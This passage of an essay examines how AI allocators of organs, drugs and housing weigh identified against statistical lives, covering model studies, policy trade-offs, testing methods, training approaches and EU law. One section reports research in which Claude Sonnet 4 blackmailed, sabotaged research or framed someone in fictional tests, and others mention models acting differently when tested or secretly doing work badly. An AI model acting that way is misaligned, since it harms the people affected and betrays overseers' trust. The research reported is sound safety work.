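Both studies let models see their earlier answers, which may also explain part of the difference. In the first study, most pairs had an obvious winner, so a model may have fallen into the habit of picking one. In the second, every pair was nearly equal, so a model that began by deciding randomly had reason to continue. When the researchers put each question in a fresh conversation, the two studies' results became more alike. Random choices in the second study fell from 83 to 64 per cent. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Pro began to toss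 a coin every time for two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 did so for one.

The first study also used older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku) than the second (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7). Only Llama 3.3 70B appeared in both, and it was the most sensitive to the wording of the random option. Testing the newer models on the three drinking pairs, with and without a sentence about equal prospects, would separate the effect of the models from the effect of the prompt.

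Choosing at random loses no expected lives when two patients would benefit equally, as in the later kidney study. If a transplant would save one patient with a probability of 0.9 and the other with a probability of 0.5, tossing a coin saves 0.7 lives on average, 0.2 fewer than giving the transplant to the first patient. An allocator therefore needs to recognise when patients' prospects are equal. The researchers had settled this in advance by stating in the prompt that they were.

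Neither study varied how much the model knew about each patient. A model that tosses a coin between two equally detailed profiles might still choose a patient with a name and a family over one identified only by a record number, even if both would gain the same number of years. Raiyan's shared budget suggests that some models would do this.

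## What to train into an AI system that allocates

A developer who doesn't want an allocator to favour the patient with a name and a family has to decide what the allocator should do instead. It could give every life equal weight, or give extra weight to people with a low chance of survival, whoever they are. It could use identification only to break ties, or give identified people a fixed, published weight above 1. Or it could apply the rule of the institution responsible for the decision and refer possible exceptions to a person.

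### One patient and 150 others

Suppose a regional health fund can afford to treat Nadia or to improve infection control for 150 dialysis patients, but not both. Nadia will die this month without an expensive drug and is certain to recover with it. Better infection control would raise each dialysis patient's chance of surviving the year from 90 to 91 per cent. That would save 1.5 lives on average, but nobody can tell which patients would be saved.

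| Policy | Value of treating Nadia | Value of infection control | What the fund pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 1 | 1.5 | Infection control |
| Extra weight for low chances (square root) | 1 | 0.79 | Nadia's drug |
| Identification as a tie-breaker | 1 | 1.5 | Infection control |
| Published weight of 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Nadia's drug |
| Institution's rule, with exceptions referred | Set by the rule | Set by the rule | Whatever the rule favours, unless an official grants an exception |

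Extra weight for low chances and a published weight of 2 both favour Nadia, but for different reasons. Suppose a laboratory finds her disease in an unlabelled blood sample, and the hospital won't learn whose it is until after the fund has decided. If the square-root policy uses objective chances, as Stefánsson recommends, it still pays for the drug, because the drug would raise one patient's chance of survival from 0 to 1. Under the published weight, the fund would choose infection control by 1.5 to 1, because the weight doesn't apply to a patient nobody can identify.

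### What each policy costs and how people could exploit it

The argument for equal weight is that whether someone can be identified depends on what the decision-maker knows, not on the person in danger. The burden of this policy falls on Nadia and on the staff who have to tell her. Because a moving story doesn't affect the allocation, advocates have a reason to try to influence the estimates instead, and small effects on large groups are the easiest to exaggerate. If a supplier persuaded the fund that infection control raised survival among the 150 patients by 1.5 percentage points instead of 1, the estimated benefit of infection control would rise by 0.75 lives. About 15 of these patients die in a normal year, give or take four, so nobody could detect the exaggeration from the number of deaths.

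The case for favouring patients with low chances rests on Stefánsson's claim that an extra chance of survival matters more to someone who has almost none. But the policy gives up half a life on average when it treats Nadia, and it gives doctors more reason to understate a patient's chances. Suppose a patient has a 20 per cent chance of survival without treatment and a 90 per cent chance with it, but the doctor reports the first figure as 5 per cent. The false report raises the treatment's value by 45 per cent under the square root, compared with 21 per cent under equal weight. The fund could get the estimate from someone other than the patient's own doctor, and could check whether a doctor's untreated patients survive more often than predicted.

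When two options would save equally many lives, favouring the identified person reassures the public a little and sacrifices no lives. But exact ties are rare, so the policy won't make much difference unless it also treats near-ties as ties. The margin for near-ties then works like a weight. If the fund treats a 10 per cent difference as a tie, the allocator behaves as if *w* were 1.1. Advocates then only need to dispute an estimate until their client's case falls inside the margin. A lottery would break the same ties and give the unidentified people a chance too.

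A fair public process of the kind Daniels proposed could produce a published weight of 2 for identified lives. Publishing the weight lets people see how many lives are lost by using it, which was 125 over the 1,000 varied choices considered earlier. But it also rewards anyone who can turn statistical people into identified ones. Suppose the dialysis unit buys a test that picks out in advance the patients who account for half of the 1.5 lives that infection control would save. Those 0.75 lives now count double, so the value of infection control rises from 1.5 to 2.25 and exceeds the value of treating Nadia. The test reverses the decision without increasing the number of lives that infection control would save. Hospitals that could afford such tests would gain at the expense of those that couldn't.

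The main reason to apply the institution's rule is that the fund has the authority to choose, since it answers to the public for its choices and the developer does not. This policy doesn't fully replace the other four, because the fund's rule must still give Nadia some weight. The allocator also repeats the rule's mistakes, such as the five-year limit that disadvantaged young liver patients.

Under this policy, personal stories can most affect decisions about exceptions. An official who hears about Nadia but not about the dialysis patients may grant a request that is ineligible under the rule. If officials do this often, the system as a whole has an unpublished *w* above 1. Advocates could learn which claims trigger a referral, and AI assistants could write thousands of appeals that make those claims. The fund could limit these problems by referring only cases with a new fact that staff can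 check, and by showing the official the expected loss to other patients alongside the appeal.

### The weight, the facts and the manner

Training can shape how much weight (*w*) an allocator gives to identified people, how it responds to relevant facts about a person, and how it listens and explains. An allocator can treat people as individuals even with *w* = 1.

Suppose the alternative to treating Nadia would save 0.7 lives on average and, according to her file, the drug has a 60 per cent chance of working for her. An allocator with *w* = 1 picks the alternative. Her doctor then sends a test result that raises the drug's chance of working to 80 per cent, and the same allocator picks Nadia. It has responded to a fact about her in particular, and would do the same for anyone with that result. An allocator with *w* = 3 that never read the result would also have picked her, even if the result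 had shown that the drug could not work.

How an allocator treats a person need not affect what it decides. It can ask Nadia what her file leaves out, tell her which facts counted and explain how to correct a mistake, and still fund infection control. One reason to treat her this way, given in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, is that people need to understand how an AI is treating them and why, so that they can question it.

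A kind refusal must also be honest. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It lets Claude choose what to emphasise out of compassion, but not create a false impression. By that standard, a letter to Nadia could express regret and explain that the fund had spent the money on protecting other patients, but it could not tell her that the drug was wrong for her.

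Training may accidentally link kindness with granting requests. Askell and colleagues write that teaching a model even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of what it is. A model trained on thousands of kind replies that all grant the request might learn that being kind means saying yes.

The style of training texts can matter too. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) trained a small language model on sets of 100 short passages about animals. Passages with emotional words or a story-like structure left the model more favourable to animal welfare than matched passages without them. Both effects were smaller in a larger model, and the experiment did not test allocation. The results are still a reason to include kind refusals among the training examples and to check whether moving examples have changed the weight the system gives to identified lives.

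### Testing for the effect of a name and a story

Testers can check whether an allocator responds to stories by giving it the same applicant twice, once with the name, family history and caseworker's full account, and once with only the facts that the city's rule uses. They keep all the other applicants' files the same and measure how much the applicant's chance of getting a flat changes. They should concentrate on applicants near the cut-off, since a story is unlikely to change the result for someone ranked third or 390th.

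Suppose they test 400 pairs and the decision differs in 40 of them, 30 times in favour of the version with the story and 10 times against it. The story has raised applicants' chances by five percentage points on average. If stories made no difference, 40 differing decisions would split at least this unevenly in only about one in 450 tests.

Holding the facts fixed is difficult because stories often imply facts. From a description of a child who sleeps in her coat, a reader infers that the room is cold. Two people who haven't seen the allocator's decisions should therefore list the relevant facts in each version and remove any differences. A third version, padded with dull details to the length of the story, would show whether the model favours longer files. Testers should also shuffle the files and start a new conversation each time, because models' choices between kidney patients sometimes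 depended on the order of the patients or on earlier answers.

An allocator that ignored the files would pass this test. Testers should therefore also change one relevant fact, such as the number of nights an applicant has slept outside, while keeping the story the same, and check that the ranking changes.

### Measuring the weight

We can't measure *w* by removing a story, because every applicant in the queue is an individual with a file. We need a choice between identified and statistical people who are otherwise alike. Suppose a hospital can save either five patients with a fatal disease, known only by their record numbers, or some other patients with the same disease, whose blood samples have lost their labels. Treatment is certain to work for both groups, and anyone left untreated will die.

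Testers vary the number of unlabelled patients until the model picks each group half the time. If the model is indifferent between five identified patients and seven unlabelled ones, its *w* is 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4. A model that always gives the same answer to the same choice will switch suddenly, perhaps between six and eight unlabelled patients, which puts its *w* between 1.2 and 1.6. Larger groups would narrow that range. If a model never switches, however many unlabelled patients there are, no finite *w* describes it.

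Testers can then replace the unlabelled patients with a large group whose chances of survival each rise by one percentage point. Comparing the two results lets them distinguish a preference for helping identified people from a preference for helping people who face concentrated risk.

| Policy | Result when the others are unlabelled patients | Result when the others rise from 90 to 91 per cent |
|---|---|---|
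| Equal weight | 1 | 1 |
| Extra weight for low chances (square root) | 1 | 1.9 |
| Identification as a tie-breaker | 1, with the identified patients winning the tie | 1, with the identified patients winning the tie |
| Published weight of 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Institution's rule | The rule's own weight | Depends on how the rule treats spread risks |

A model might give the right answer to such a question and still favour the people with detailed files when it allocates real resources. Testers should therefore present the choice in the same format as the cases the model will handle. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for its models, requires a model to act as if its actions will have real effects, even if it is probably in a test. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow these rules.

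### Learning from raters and from people's choices

Developers often train models on ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a *preference model* learns to predict which they will prefer, and training rewards the answers it scores highly. A rater who reads a warm letter granting Nadia her drug doesn't see the dialysis patients, and so is in much the same position as someone who reads only about Rokia. Developers could reduce this problem by showing raters everyone affected and asking them to rate the decision separately from the letter that explains it.

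A preference model can also be a poor guide in unfamiliar situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI behaving well in ethical dilemmas. The training worked less well when they chose the examples by a preference model's scores than when they used another model only to screen out bad behaviour. They suspect that the preference model scored behaviour in those dilemmas poorly.

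Dickerson and colleagues trained four open-weight models to copy people's choices directly. In their data, 132 people had each decided 40 cases involving two kidney patients. The models learned from 30 decisions per person, 3,960 in all, and then predicted each person's remaining ten.

| Method | Accuracy when a patient must be chosen (%) | Accuracy when a coin toss is allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
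| Language models before training | 54 to 58 | 41 to 46 |
| Language models after training | 69 to 77 | 56 to 66 |
| Simple decision tree | 78 | 64 |

Training made a real difference and brought the models' preferences about drinking and dependents closer to people's. But a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, did about as well as the best language model. A hospital that only wanted to reproduce these choices could use the tree and read its rules. The same 132 people supplied the training and test decisions, so the results don't show how well the models would predict other people's decisions.

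The trained models often tossed coins in the wrong cases. In more than 60 per cent of the cases where they tossed a coin, the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to toss one in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had. An allocator with this fault would leave some clear cases to chance and decide some close ones as if they were clear.

A model cannot learn *w* from this kind of data, because every case involved two individual patients. Developers would have to collect choices between identified and statistical people, and many people may have no settled view about how to make them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about choosing between kidney patients. Four changed their opinions during the discussion and six were unsure of their judgements.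 Training on quick answers would treat first reactions and considered views alike. Developers could instead tell people how many people would die as a result of their answer and let them revise it.

Most of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed did not want a model to replace human decision-makers. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with significant human oversight.

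### Instructions and stated principles

A city can write an instruction in an afternoon, publish it and change it later. But instructions can have unintended effects. In Raiyan's experiments, telling models to think step by step widened the gap between named and unnamed victims. Telling them to think about cost-effectiveness closed the gap, but that instruction would suit a policy of equal weight better than one of favouring people with low chances.

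The city could avoid relying on the model's judgement about the weight by splitting the job. A language model would read the letters and record the facts that the rule uses, and ordinary software would do the calculation with the city's published *w*. The developer would then need to train only the model's handling of facts and its manner. The model could still favour stories if it estimated larger benefits for applicants who wrote well, so testers should also check whether a story changes the facts the model records.

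If a language model has to make the decision itself, the best evidence supports teaching it the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced this to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for that behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

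A much smaller set of conversations, in which a person faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, worked just as well despite looking quite different from the test. Their quality mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the trained model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

An allocator's developer could copy this approach by writing down why two applicants with the same facts get the same priority, then training the model on conversations in which it explains this to a caseworker who wants an exception. The cases used to test for *w* and for the effect of stories should stay out of the training data. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on cases like those in their test, its score improved, but its misconduct did not fall on a separate, broader check.

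The method might not work for *w*. Blackmail is plainly wrong, but the reasons for a particular *w* are disputed, and a model that has read both sides may be harder to change through training. Models can also learn a principle without applying it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on Anthropic's principles still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe.

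Good behaviour may also fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the blackmail test, the model almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that, in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who trains an allocator on flats and kidneys should therefore test it on ventilators and cash aid before assuming it has learned a general rule.

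### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Askell and colleagues include "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" in a list of values for Claude to weigh, along with individual wellbeing and the protection of vulnerable groups. The list is neither ranked nor weighted, so it doesn't determine *w*. Their suggestion to imagine 1,000 people sending Claude the same message is more useful. They regard Claude's responses as more like policies than individual choices because so many people write to it. An allocator that gives extra priority for a moving letter should likewise consider what would happen if everyone in the queue who could write one did. The letters would give their writers no advantage over one another, but would put people who couldn't write one at a disadvantage.

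Anthropic's guidelines generally favour good judgement over strict rules, except where mistakes would be very harmful, where judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. Allocating organs or housing meets all three conditions, so the guidelines support a fairly strict rule. However, Anthropic wrote them for its general-access models, and they might not fully apply to a specialised allocator.

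Both companies give considerable authority to whoever deploys the model. Askell and colleagues compare the deployer to a relatively trusted employer, whose reasonable instructions Claude can follow without being given reasons. OpenAI requires its models to obey the developer of an application unless a higher rule forbids it. A moral plea from someone with less authority must not change how the model interprets its instructions, even if the person says thousands of people will die. The model can therefore use an applicant's letter as evidence but should not take orders from it. If the city's rule counts medical facts, the model should use a diagnosis in the letter and ignore a demand to put the writer first.

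Claude acts on behalf of its users and considers other people's interests without representing them. If applicants talked to the allocator as users, it would have to act on behalf of each of them while also ranking them against people outside the conversation. The city could avoid this conflict by having one model interview applicants and another rank the files.

The policy of referring exceptions fits OpenAI's rules well. A model must stay within the scope that the user or developer has approved, even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest, and must ask for approval to go further. It also may not pursue moral goals of its own. A model told to use a *w* of 2 therefore shouldn't quietly use 1 because it finds the argument for equal weight convincing. Anthropic gives its model more freedom to act on conscience. Claude may refuse an instruction that it considers seriously unethical,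 but it must refuse openly and may not secretly do the job badly.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to reduce or withdraw those benefits and services. Systems that rank emergency calls or emergency patients are also high-risk. A high-risk system must have human overseers who can disregard or override its output. Public bodies must also assess how it might affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Someone who receives a significant adverse decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

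The Act originally scheduled these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest. The General Data Protection Regulation already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people.

Having an official sign off on the list might not be enough to exempt a city from that restriction. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a priority score that officials almost always follow.

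None of these rules sets a *w*, though they make it harder to hide one. If a city gave double weight to some applicants, anyone who lost a place as a result could argue that the weight was a main element of the decision. The dialysis patients in Nadia's case would find it much harder to use that right, because the fund made no individual decision about any of them and none of them can know whether infection control would have saved them. The fund therefore has to consider their interests when it assesses the system, before using it.
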